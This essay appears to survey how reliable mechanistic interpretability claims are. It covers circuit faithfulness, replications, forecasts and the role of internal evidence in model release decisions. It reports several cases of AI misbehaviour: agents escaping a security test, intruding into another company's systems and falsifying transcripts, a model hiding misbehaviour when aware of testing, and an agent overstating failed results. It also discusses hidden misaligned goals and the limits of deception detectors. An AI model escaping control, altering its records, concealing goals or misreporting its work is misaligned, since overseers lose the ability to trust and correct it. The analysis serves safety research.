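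Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable circuits do not prove that the mechanism is unidentifiable, since more data or better estimates might make the circuits agree. But when they measured effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's importance across prompts was still often close to half the average, so some of the instability comes from the model itself. Their measure of instability also counts every connection equally, so a core of connections could stay the same while minor ones change, much as Gerasimov and colleagues found for SAE features.

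### Scores that favour the worse circuit

A researcher with several candidate circuits will usually choose the most faithful. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then checked how often it gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. For the task about years, they instead counted any later year as right.

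One study ran four circuit-finding algorithms on four language-model tasks and replaced activity outside each circuit with activity from other prompts. Depending on the algorithm, the score favoured the circuit that did worse on the new prompts in 13% to 24% of pairs of circuits.

Most of these mistakes made little difference. The favoured circuit did worse by only one or two percentage points on average, or one or two of the 100 test prompts, so many of the reversals could be due to chance. The two measures can also disagree for a legitimate reason, because when two answers are almost tied, a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still give the other answer.

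The results were much worse when the researchers replaced activity outside the circuit with zeros. In one experiment, they made rival circuits by swapping some connections in published circuits for others. On the task about years, zeroing gave the worse circuit the higher score in 53% of pairs, which is slightly worse than chance. The average loss in these cases was about 26 percentage points. In artificial models with known mechanisms, some altered circuits scored higher than the real mechanism while behaving much less like the model.

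Geng and colleagues attribute such failures partly to ablation changing the signals that a circuit's components normally receive from outside the circuit. Circuits that tolerate this change score higher. To test this explanation, they took 100 pairs that the score had consistently ranked wrongly and restored some of the outside signals to their normal values. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking and also worked on new prompts. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so the experiment shows that outside signals can determine which circuit ranks higher, but not how often they do so in practice.

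They also compared published circuits with alternatives. The indirect object identification circuit matched 99% of the model's answers, but 30 circuits of the same size from one algorithm averaged 98%. The published circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions matched only 34%, and three of the four algorithms found circuits that did slightly better on average.

### Dividing confidence between two circuits

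Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI have tried to make circuits easier to read by training language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. For a simple task, they prune the model until only a small circuit is left. A later replication confirmed that these circuits tend to be small and look interpretable, but found that some misrepresent the original model. In one pruned circuit, a head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, although in the original model it attends to a person's name. The circuit still worked because the information the head copied was strong only at names. Pruning also produced a circuit of about 30 components that was over 95% accurate on a nonsense task, answering "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's.

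Another task shows how two circuits can pass the same test. The model has to continue "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". If every sentence mentions one man and one woman, at least two circuits succeed:

- The first-name circuit chooses the pronoun that fits Leo.
- The second-name circuit chooses the pronoun that doesn't fit Mia.

If Samuel replaces Mia, the first-name circuit still outputs "him" but the second-name circuit outputs "her". In one of the models, the full network got 81% of such sentences right, so it can't have relied on the second-name circuit alone. Yet when the replication repeated the pruning with different random seeds, many runs produced only the second-name circuit.

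Suppose a researcher has tested only sentences with one man and one woman, and both circuits got every answer right. To divide confidence between them using Bayes' rule, the researcher multiplies each explanation's probability before the test by the chance of the observed result if that explanation is true, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Both circuits predicted the result equally well, so the test doesn't favour either. If the researcher had no preference beforehand and reserved 10% for explanations nobody has thought of, which might also have passed, each circuit has a probability of only 45% despite its perfect score.

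Now suppose the researcher tries sentences with two men or two women, and the model gets most of them right. The chances in the table are invented, but anyone doing this calculation has to choose some.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of this result if true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the first name | 45% | 90% | 85% |
| The model uses the second name | 45% | 5% | 5% |
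| Something else | 10% | 50% | 10% |

One test for which the two explanations predict different results changed the probabilities more than any number of tests that both would pass. If the researcher had claimed 95% confidence in the first-name circuit before running that test, the expected Brier score would have been 0.50, compared with 0.25 for stating 45%. At that point, 90% confidence was already justified for the weaker claim that the model uses the gender of one of the two names. Joshi and colleagues' advice to claim only what the surviving explanations have in common is therefore also a sensible way to stay calibrated.

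Many of the 45,000 explanations of the XOR network differ only in trivial details, so dividing confidence equally among all of them would be a mistake. A researcher can instead group explanations that make the same predictions about the cases of interest, then divide the probability among the groups.

### When one good account is enough

Méloux and colleagues (2025) also consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict or control a model. They note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results. They interpret the dispute over the interpretability illusion in a similar way. The researchers who rejected the label "illusion" argued in part that their explanations still supported prediction and control, even if a patch sometimes used a pathway that is normally idle.

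This reply is convincing when the rival explanations agree about everything the user needs to know. For example, if Wu and colleagues' program proves that a network answers at least 95% of inputs correctly, the proof holds even if someone later finds a completely different explanation. A researcher who wants to steer a model only on the kinds of prompts already tested also doesn't need to identify a unique mechanism. In both cases, the claim being scored is about behaviour, and it can deserve high confidence even when a claim about the mechanism does not.

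The comparison with physics doesn't hold for new inputs. The two formulations of mechanics agree in every experiment, but the two pronoun circuits agreed only on sentences that named one man and one woman. Someone who used the second-name circuit to predict the model's behaviour would have been wrong about most sentences with two men or two women. Testing a wider range of inputs reduces this risk, but researchers can't test every input to a language model as they can for a network that rearranges five objects.

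Someone who wants to remove a behaviour also needs more than a sufficient account of it. The account may cover only one of several mechanisms that produce the same answer, and the others can compensate when that one is disabled, as happened when researchers ablated the name mover heads in the indirect object identification circuit. A developer could therefore completely disable a genuine mechanism behind a dangerous capability without removing the capability.

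## Replication and forecasting of interpretability results

Researchers re-tested the indirect object identification circuit, induction heads and Anthropic's SAE features partly because they were famous, so the results don't show how far to trust an ordinary paper. Judging that would require a base rate, the share of all published mechanistic claims that hold when other people test them, and nobody has published one for the field. The available evidence consists of statistical tests that one team ran on six circuits, checks of the code behind 30 projects, and scattered reports of replications. A few researchers have also attached probabilities to predictions, which allows calibration to be measured more directly.

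### Six circuits under the same tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applies the same tests to six circuits. Two are from transformers compiled with Tracr, so the researchers knew the correct circuits in advance. Earlier work had found the other four in trained models: circuits for indirect object identification and for completing a date with a later year in GPT-2 small, and circuits for induction and for documenting Python functions in toy transformers.

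The researchers tested each circuit against three ideals:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should perform as well as the full model. The researchers counted the prompts on which the circuit scored higher than the model. A perfect substitute would come out ahead about half the time, and they allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence.** Ablating the circuit should remove everything the model knows about the task. The scores of what is left should then be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores on the same prompts.
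- **Minimality.** Every connection should matter. The researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured how much the score changed when they removed a connection from one of those. Removing a genuine connection should change the score more than at least 90% of these removals. A single unnecessary connection was enough to fail the circuit.

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
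|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Toy transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Toy transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The four circuits from trained models passed three of their 12 tests, but this doesn't mean that a quarter of circuit claims are true. Wang and colleagues, for example, never said that their circuit met these ideals, and had reported its failures on their own test of completeness. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of a difference, so a circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far above it on half of the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass.

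Passing the tests of equivalence and independence is also ambiguous, because a circuit passes whenever the data don't reveal a violation. Shi and colleagues did not study how often these tests miss violations.

The circuits did much better on easier tests. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the two toy circuits were more faithful than random ones containing 30%. Ablating any of the four did more damage than ablating a random set of equally many connections outside it. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the later-year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object identification circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

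Readers can therefore be fairly confident that these circuits contain parts that matter for the task, but any claim that a circuit contains all of those parts and nothing else is unlikely to be true. Six well-known circuits are too few to put a percentage on either judgement.

Oddly, for the two GPT-2 circuits, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This happened when the researchers patched in activity from altered prompts, but not when they used zeros. They concluded that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit by.

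### Rerunning the research

AI agents have made it easier to check whole projects. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a checker on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The checker compares a project's conclusions with its recorded results, reruns the code, and tries to repeat the experiments without seeing the original report. It also looks for at least one new model and one new example on which the finding holds.

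They applied it to 30 projects. Ten were repositories from human researchers, including the ROME repository, which contains a method for editing a model's factual knowledge. In another ten, an AI agent had redone established work, such as the studies of indirect object identification, induction heads and copy suppression. In the last ten, an agent had explored open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

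More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence. These rates are high partly because there were up to 11 checks of reproducibility alone, and failing a check in any of three runs counted as a failure. On average, the human repositories passed 79% of the individual checks and the redone studies passed 75%. Some checks, such as whether the code repeats itself, have no bearing on whether a mechanism exists. Others matter more. For example, one human repository lacked the code for several experiments reported in its paper, so nobody could repeat them from the published files.

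Three of the researchers reviewed the same projects, one per project, and agreed with more than 80% of the checker's verdicts. The checker caught 67 of the 87 failures the reviewers found and reported 51 that they had missed.

The redone studies show that a replication can fail because of the replicator. When the agent redid the work on indirect object identification, its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so the circuit favoured the wrong name on average. Several human teams have got Wang and colleagues' circuit to work, so the agent's failure is no evidence against it. The agent still reported that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the published conclusion during training. If so, an agent's successful replications of famous papers are also weaker evidence.

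Second Look Research, which produces open-source replications of interpretability and other AI safety research, ran a fellowship for this work in the summer of 2026. It says it has replicated several influential papers, and that many of its most interesting results came from repeating old experiments on newer models. For example, Google's findings on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning also held for GPT-5.5. The group has described individual results but not a success rate, and its main examples are more about what models do than which of their parts are responsible. Its members found that some code was incomplete and some settings differed from those in the papers.

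Less formal reports are more negative. *zroe1's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, describes trouble replicating several well-received AI safety papers. zroe1 called one of them "mostly false" and said its good statistics depended on a very specific evaluation setup. zroe1 declined to name the papers, so readers can't tell whether they made claims about mechanisms or whether their authors would accept the verdict. The post is evidence that such failures occur, but people are more likely to write about a failed replication than a successful one.

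No one has collected interpretability replications and negative results in one place. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, they are scattered across blog posts, social media threads, chat servers and private messages, some of which may disappear. The time needed to check a paper doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. zroe1 thought a junior researcher could establish how solid a paper is in 10 to 25 hours, and human reviewers using a checklist in the study by Bai and colleagues averaged 3.35 hours on each human-written repository.

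Even a complete collection of replications would need sorting, because "replication" covers several tests. Running the original code on the original model mostly checks that the files are complete. Rewriting the code from scratch, as Miller and colleagues did for their work on faithfulness, is more likely to expose bugs and poor design choices. Repeating the experiment on another model tests whether the result generalizes.

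A dispute about introspection illustrates the last kind. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that some Claude models could sometimes notice a concept he had inserted into their activations. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no such ability in Meta's model. Its author concludes that introspection is not a general property of large models trained as assistants, and suspects that something about Anthropic's training makes the difference. But another team saw hints of introspection in two smaller open models by measuring shifts in logits instead of requiring a correct answer.

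The failure on Llama is evidence against a broad generalisation that Lindsey had offered only as one possible explanation, not against his observations about Claude. Recording it in a tally as "failed to replicate" would make him look more overconfident than he was.

### Casper's ten forecasts

Stephen Casper, the critic who thought Anthropic had oversold its 2024 paper on SAE features, made the clearest numerical forecast. About two weeks before the paper appeared, he gave probabilities for ten things it might contain. The table shortens his wording, which is reproduced in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold. Casper judged the outcomes himself.

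| What the paper would contain | Probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inspecting what activates features | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Hand-picked features turned up or down | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 0.80 | 1 | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tuning through an SAE that beats methods such as LoRA | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0400 |
| Evidence that running a model through its SAE removes abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0400 |
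| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Finding and fixing a new bug that was not in that data | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Using an SAE to detect anomalies without prior examples | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Training a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Arbitrary edits, not chosen to suit the features | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |

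The squared differences add up to 0.2226, so the Brier score is about 0.022, far below the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would give. All of Casper's forecasts were on the correct side of 50%.

Casper's probabilities add up to 3.74 expected successes, and he counted three. If the probabilities were exactly right and the items independent, three or fewer successes would occur about 43% of the time, so the shortfall is almost no evidence about his calibration. His Brier score was lower than the roughly 0.10 expected from a perfectly calibrated forecaster with these probabilities. This is at most weak evidence that he was too cautious, because perfect calibration would still produce this exact set of outcomes 25% of the time.

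Casper used a different formula, which gave the paper 1 − p points for each success and subtracted p points for each failure. The total was the 3 successes minus the 3.74 he expected, or −0.74. This score measures whether the paper did better or worse than he expected, not how accurate his forecasts were. He took the negative total as a sign that the paper had underperformed, although a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

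Much of Casper's success also came from easy predictions. He pointed out that researchers had already published results like the first three, so the seven harder items are a better test. He expected one of the seven to happen and none did, an outcome that had a 33% chance if he was well calibrated.

The scoring also depended on his judgement. He counted Anthropic's work on safety-relevant features as a demonstration of a useful type of task. He did not count it as fixing a harmful behaviour, because the researchers hadn't shown that their approach could compete with other methods. Counting it as both would have raised his Brier score to 0.072, and counting it as neither would have raised it to 0.082.

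Casper forecast what a paper would contain. Anthropic might have left out an experiment because it failed or nobody tried it. The paper could also have contained all ten items while misnaming half of its features. Casper showed that he knew what the field was likely to publish next, which is a different skill from knowing which published mechanisms are real.

### Other dated forecasts

The Manifold market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* covered the whole field and allowed more time. It would resolve "yes" if researchers publicly accomplished at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Its creator invited objections before resolving it "no". The market probability was 16% in an earlier snapshot, which gives a Brier score of 0.026 for that moment.

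Three of the items had already happened, so a "yes" required five of the seven hard ones that remained. The "no" outcome is consistent with anywhere from zero to four more successes. Only 18 people traded, so the price reflected the opinions of a small group.

Later in 2024, Casper made eight more forecasts about the next SAE paper from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. He gave a 60% chance to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour as well as established methods could, and between 10% and 20% to each of the other seven results, so he expected 1.65 successes in total. Rohin Shah of DeepMind objected that the total should be well below 1, because his team would publish a single good result on its own and might instead publish a negative one. Shah also recommended setting a date. Casper kept his numbers but promised not to complain about a paper that did one thing really well. Because "next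 paper" is loosely defined, two fair judges could score different papers.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) later found that simple methods performed about as well as SAEs on tasks where SAEs had seemed promising, such as spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data. This result should lower the forecast odds of SAEs beating strong competitors, but it does not rule out an advantage on other tasks.

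Leading researchers have also made predictions that nobody can score yet. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that Dario Amodei was optimistic in April 2025 about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. That range starts in 2030, and scoring the prediction would first require deciding what counts as an MRI. Wiblin says Neel Nanda has moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda did change his mind, but "low", "high" and "medium" could each cover a wide range of numbers.

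The closest thing to a forecast about a mechanism is still the set of guesses that some of the original authors made about Redwood's test of induction heads. Redwood did not publish those guesses, so nobody else can score them.

### Forecasting replications in other sciences

Psychologists and economists have gone much further in forecasting replication. *Predicting Replicability* (Gordon, Viganola et al., 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers traded on prediction markets and answered surveys about whether a new team would reproduce a published finding. About half of the 103 findings replicated. The markets predicted the outcome correctly for 73% of the findings, counting a price above 50% as a prediction that the finding would replicate. Market prices and average survey answers were about equally correlated with the outcomes (0.58 and 0.56).

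Two of these projects show how calibration can vary. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 economics experiments. The market implied that 75% would replicate and the survey 71%, but 11 (61%) did. In a 2018 study, many of the same researchers repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The market implied that 63% would replicate and the survey 61%, and 62% did. The forecasters may have been overconfident about the economics experiments, but they overestimated by only two or three studies.

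Language models can also predict research results. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) showed neuroscientists and language models pairs of abstracts, one real and one with altered findings. The models picked the real one 81% of the time on average and the experts 63%, where guessing would give 50%. This measures how well a model can identify the findings researchers reported, not whether those findings would replicate.

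These studies suggest that specialists often have some idea which findings are weak before anyone re-tests them, and that a simple survey captures most of what they know. Interpretability researchers may well have similar knowledge about their colleagues' claims. A survey would suit a small field better than a market, because only a handful of traders would set the market price.

The percentages would not carry over to interpretability, because accuracy at predicting psychology replications is little guide to accuracy at predicting whether interpretability results hold up. A psychologist who repeats an experiment recruits new people, and the effect may vanish because the first result was a fluke. An interpretability researcher who runs the same code on the same model and prompts should get nearly the same numbers. The doubt is whether the finding holds for other prompts and models, and whether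 a rival explanation is correct.

Forecasters in the social sciences also had clues that interpretability papers often omit. Gordon and colleagues found that the original p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no effect, were related to whether findings replicated. Bai and colleagues checked ten human-written repositories, and four failed the item on error bars, statistical tests and other measures of uncertainty. Language models used as forecasters may have been trained on both a famous claim and its re-tests, so a fair trial would have to use claims whose re-tests came out after the model's training.

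Replicators could easily adapt a rating system from psychology to circuit papers, scoring each level of claim separately. Transparent Replications, a project that repeats psychology studies, rates each study from 0 to 5 by the share of its main findings that replicate, so a study with four successes out of five gets a 4. In one case, the project attributed a failed replication to low statistical power and did not treat it as meaningful evidence against the original study.

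## How much confidence a safety decision needs

A developer about to release a model can't wait for researchers to measure how often mechanistic claims are correct. Anthropic already uses evidence from inside its models to help decide whether they are safe enough to release. How sure it needs to be depends on what it does with the evidence. Researchers lose a few days if a mistaken claim sends them looking for bad training data, but if it convinces them that a dangerous model is safe, they may not discover the mistake until the model has done harm.

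### Internal evidence in release decisions

Developers publish system cards describing new models' abilities and safety tests. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" interpretability methods, including SAE features and language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

*Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's system card, quotes the result of an experiment similar to earlier work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which subtracting a direction for test awareness brought out hidden misbehaviour. When researchers suppressed the new model's awareness of being tested, it became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions. Anthropic offered two explanations. The ordinary tests might have understated the model's willingness to help with misuse in deployment. Or the model might recognise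 misuse partly by checking whether it is being tested, in which case the researchers had disabled a safeguard that would normally work. The first explanation implies a higher risk than the second, and the reviewer thought it should not be hard to test which was right.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the same model uses such evidence as part of a larger argument. Anthropic was trying to rule out a coherent misaligned goal, meaning a dangerous aim that the model pursues across many situations while hiding it. Its three main claims were that its training methods are unlikely to produce such a goal, that its tests found no sign of one, and that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding one from those tests. It considered none of these claims sufficient alone. Interpretability researchers contributed several person-weeks of open-ended investigation.

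| What Anthropic concluded | Stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Recent models such as Claude Opus 4.5 were not concealing a misaligned goal | "Further reassured" by limited work on their internals |
| The investigation of Opus 4.6's internals would have caught a misaligned goal active in many contexts | "Likely, though not certain" |
| It would have caught misalignment that appears only in contexts the researchers did not study | Not likely |
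| The alignment assessment as a whole rules out a dangerous coherent goal | "High but not perfect confidence" |
| Misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 could lead to a catastrophe | "Very low but not negligible" risk |

This is more careful than much of the wording in research papers, because Anthropic says which kind of problem its investigation would probably miss. It also says it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to settle the matter only by studying them. But anyone relying on the investigation to have caught a hidden goal would need a number instead of "likely".

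Later system cards have used similar evidence. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic looked for unstated awareness of testing in Claude Mythos Preview and checked whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* describes that card as thorough and honest about its limits, but concludes that some of its verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant. One reason is that the models grading the tests came largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

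Some important investigations have had no evidence from inside the model. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The evaluation group METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful small-scale falsifications. Henry (*Unread, Not Unreadable*, 2026) searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of "activation" or "interpretability". METR could not query the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

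### Tools that turn activations into text

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a full account of how models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives its new priority as research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the change is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that translate activations into text now feed Anthropic's production monitors, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. On monitoring in general, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly warns that many techniques are new and their limits are poorly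 understood.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one tool of this kind, which consists of two language models adapted from the model under study. The first receives activations from a single token and writes a description of them. The second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the first model learns to write descriptions that the second can use.

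The evaluated tools explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations. This figure measures how well the activations can be rebuilt from the tools' text, not how many of the text's statements are true. Nothing in the training objective requires the text to be true, or even readable. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, for instance, a tool might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The wrong king could still help rebuild the activations if he belongs to the right dynasty.

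Researchers can catch this kind of mistake by reading the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false statements usually got the theme right, and that statements were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They therefore look for themes that repeat across descriptions and don't rely on details.

Statements about what a model believes are harder to check because nobody knows the right answer, so the researchers tested them indirectly. The tool's output mentioned awareness of testing more often on tests than on real conversations, and less often when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports rates of 26% for problems in one coding benchmark and under 1% for real traffic. This suggests that the tool detects something related to test awareness, but it doesn't show that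 the model suspected a test on exactly 26% of the problems. A tool that tends to describe the theme of a text might mention testing simply because the text looks like a test.

An experiment on poetry gives some causal evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and a description of its activations suggested it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's original activations. The ending often changed to "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd text.

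The tool has also given researchers useful leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the tool's descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers looked through the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies. The descriptions helped them find this faulty data, but the data itself is the evidence for their conclusion.

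The tool's developers ran all of these tests, and a result for one version may not apply to the next. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues) introduced another Anthropic technique, which lists the concepts a model is ready to put into words. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey had found that noise from some positions in the text was corrupting the technique's readings, and they released a more reliable version (*Circuits Updates*, 2026).

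### Why finding nothing proves little

Nanda no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The argument for that view is that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he rejected this argument because it assumes that interpretability has no flaws as serious as those of behavioural tests. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though his case did not depend on the figure.

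Nanda's main concern was how to show that a model is not deceptive. A researcher who finds a mechanism for deception has evidence that the model is deceptive, but one who finds nothing may have missed it. Models seem to contain some clean, interpretable structure and a long tail of messy rules for special cases. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the clean part but wasn't sure. He asked whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule deception out. A capable model might also learn to organise its computations in ways that researchers' tools cannot read.

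He was not very confident that these problems would last, because large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people have not. He still recommended using lightweight probes to decide which cases warrant a more intensive check.

One commenter suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model wouldn't have to prove that it contained no deception, because they could run only the part they understood and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another replied that existing explanations recover more like 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they cover. Even a much higher percentage might not be enough, because the exact feature strengths in an SAE's reconstruction can carry information that nobody has interpreted.

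Another commenter pointed to probes that had detected strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy. Nanda said he would be "shocked" if probes could give more than 99% confidence on new generations of models and unfamiliar situations, though he thought they might for a well-studied model in a well-studied domain. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a probe will be as accurate after a model's release as it was on familiar examples.

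Other replies defended interpretability by criticising the alternatives. One argument was that developers work hard to make a model's answers seem friendly, so its internals might be a more faithful guide to what it is doing. Nanda accepted in principle that this pressure was a problem for behavioural methods. A commenter who agreed with most of Nanda's argument thought he relied too much on monitoring written reasoning, because future models might reason in ways people cannot read. The recent findings about Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra support that objection and increase the need for internal evidence, though they don't make that evidence more accurate.

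### What a silent detector is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much a safety decision can depend on confidence in a mechanism. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal. Researchers have built a detector based on the claim that a certain direction in the activations is active whenever a model is concealing a goal. The detector fires on 95% of models with a hidden goal if the claim is right, but on only 5% of them if it is wrong. Either way, it also fires on 5% of models without a hidden goal.

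The detector stays silent. If the developer is 95% confident in the claim, the chance that a hidden goal would go undetected is:

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

A model without a hidden goal has a 95% chance of producing the same silence. By Bayes' rule, the remaining risk is:

(0.10 × 0.095) / (0.10 × 0.095 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 1.1%

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of confidence, and adds the risk if the detector had fired.

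| Confidence in the mechanistic claim | Chance of missing a hidden goal | Risk after silence | Risk after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.6% | 68% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 67% |
| 60% | 41% | 4.6% | 57% |
| 0% | 95% | 10% | 10% |

Overconfidence in a mechanism does the most damage when the detector finds nothing. Suppose the developer is 95% confident in the claim but the evidence justifies only 60%. If the detector raises an alarm, they put the risk at 67% when it should be 57%. They would investigate at either figure, and might then discover that the claim was wrong. If the detector finds nothing, they put the risk at 1.1% when it should be 4.6%, more than four times as high. They may then release the model, and nothing prompts them to check the claim.

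If the developer will release the model only when the risk is below 2%, they need to be at least 86% confident in the claim. For a limit of 1%, they need about 96%. No amount of confidence would get the risk below 0.5%, because the detector misses one hidden goal in 20 even when the claim is right.

Running the detector again reduces the risk only slightly, because both readings are useless if the claim behind the detector is wrong. Suppose the developer is 60% confident in that claim, and the second reading makes its own random errors. If neither reading flags anything, the risk falls only from 4.6% to 4.3%. If the second reading instead comes from a different detector, based on a separate claim that also warrants 60% confidence, the risk falls to 2.0%. Nanda similarly argues that interpretability can add value even if it is no more accurate than other methods, as long as it makes different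 mistakes.

A release decision also depends on the starting risk, although the case for learning to read models' internals may not. Henry (2026) argues in *Whatever the Odds* that people should learn to do this whether the chance of catastrophe is high or low, but he accepts that a clean reading can be falsely reassuring. If the developer had started with a risk of 1% instead of 10%, a silent detector would leave a risk of about 0.4% even with only 60% confidence in the claim. Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 is closer to this case, because it starts from the expectation that Anthropic's training seldom produces hidden goals. The internal evidence can then be fairly weak, but the conclusion depends heavily on that expectation. Anthropic bases it partly on experience with similar earlier models, and warns that the same reasoning cannot show in advance that all of its future models will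 be safe.

False alarms can also become a problem when a detector monitors a model in use. Suppose it checks a million conversations, of which 100 involve deception. Even if the mechanistic claim is right, the detector will catch about 95 of the 100 and raise about 50,000 false alarms. People could not realistically review every alarm, but the detector could still help choose which conversations to examine with another test.

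### Confidence in a safety case

A developer has to rule out more than a hidden goal. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a broad conclusion such as "deploying this model poses no unacceptable risk" into smaller claims. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied how doubts about the smaller claims affect the conclusion. They analysed a fragment of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold.

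They combined the components in two ways. One method multiplies the probabilities, which is correct if the components are independent. The other adds up the doubts, so seven doubts of 1% each leave 93% confidence. By either method, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components. With only 95% confidence in each, multiplying gives about 70% and adding the doubts gives 65%.

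A mechanistic claim could easily be the weakest part of a safety argument. If the conclusion depends on a claim that deserves 60% confidence, the argument cannot justify more than 60%, however good the rest is. Barrett and colleagues note that confidence might improve if several different arguments supported the same conclusion, so that one could fail without undermining the others. Internal evidence is safer as one of several arguments, provided that the others do not depend on it. Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 has some of this structure, because its monitoring and security measures are meant to limit the damage if the model is misaligned.

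A developer can also raise confidence by making a weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the probability of harm above a certain size is below a stated limit. The second claim is easier to support. Similarly, a developer can more easily support "we would probably have noticed a hidden goal that was active in the contexts we studied" than "the model has no hidden goals", but it then has to say what will protect people in other contexts.

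Putting a number on any of these claims is difficult. Barrett and colleagues compare the task to judging a weather forecaster by past results, but interpretability researchers have no such record for most of their claims. Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models play a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect, but a panel can still give the same wrong answer every time.

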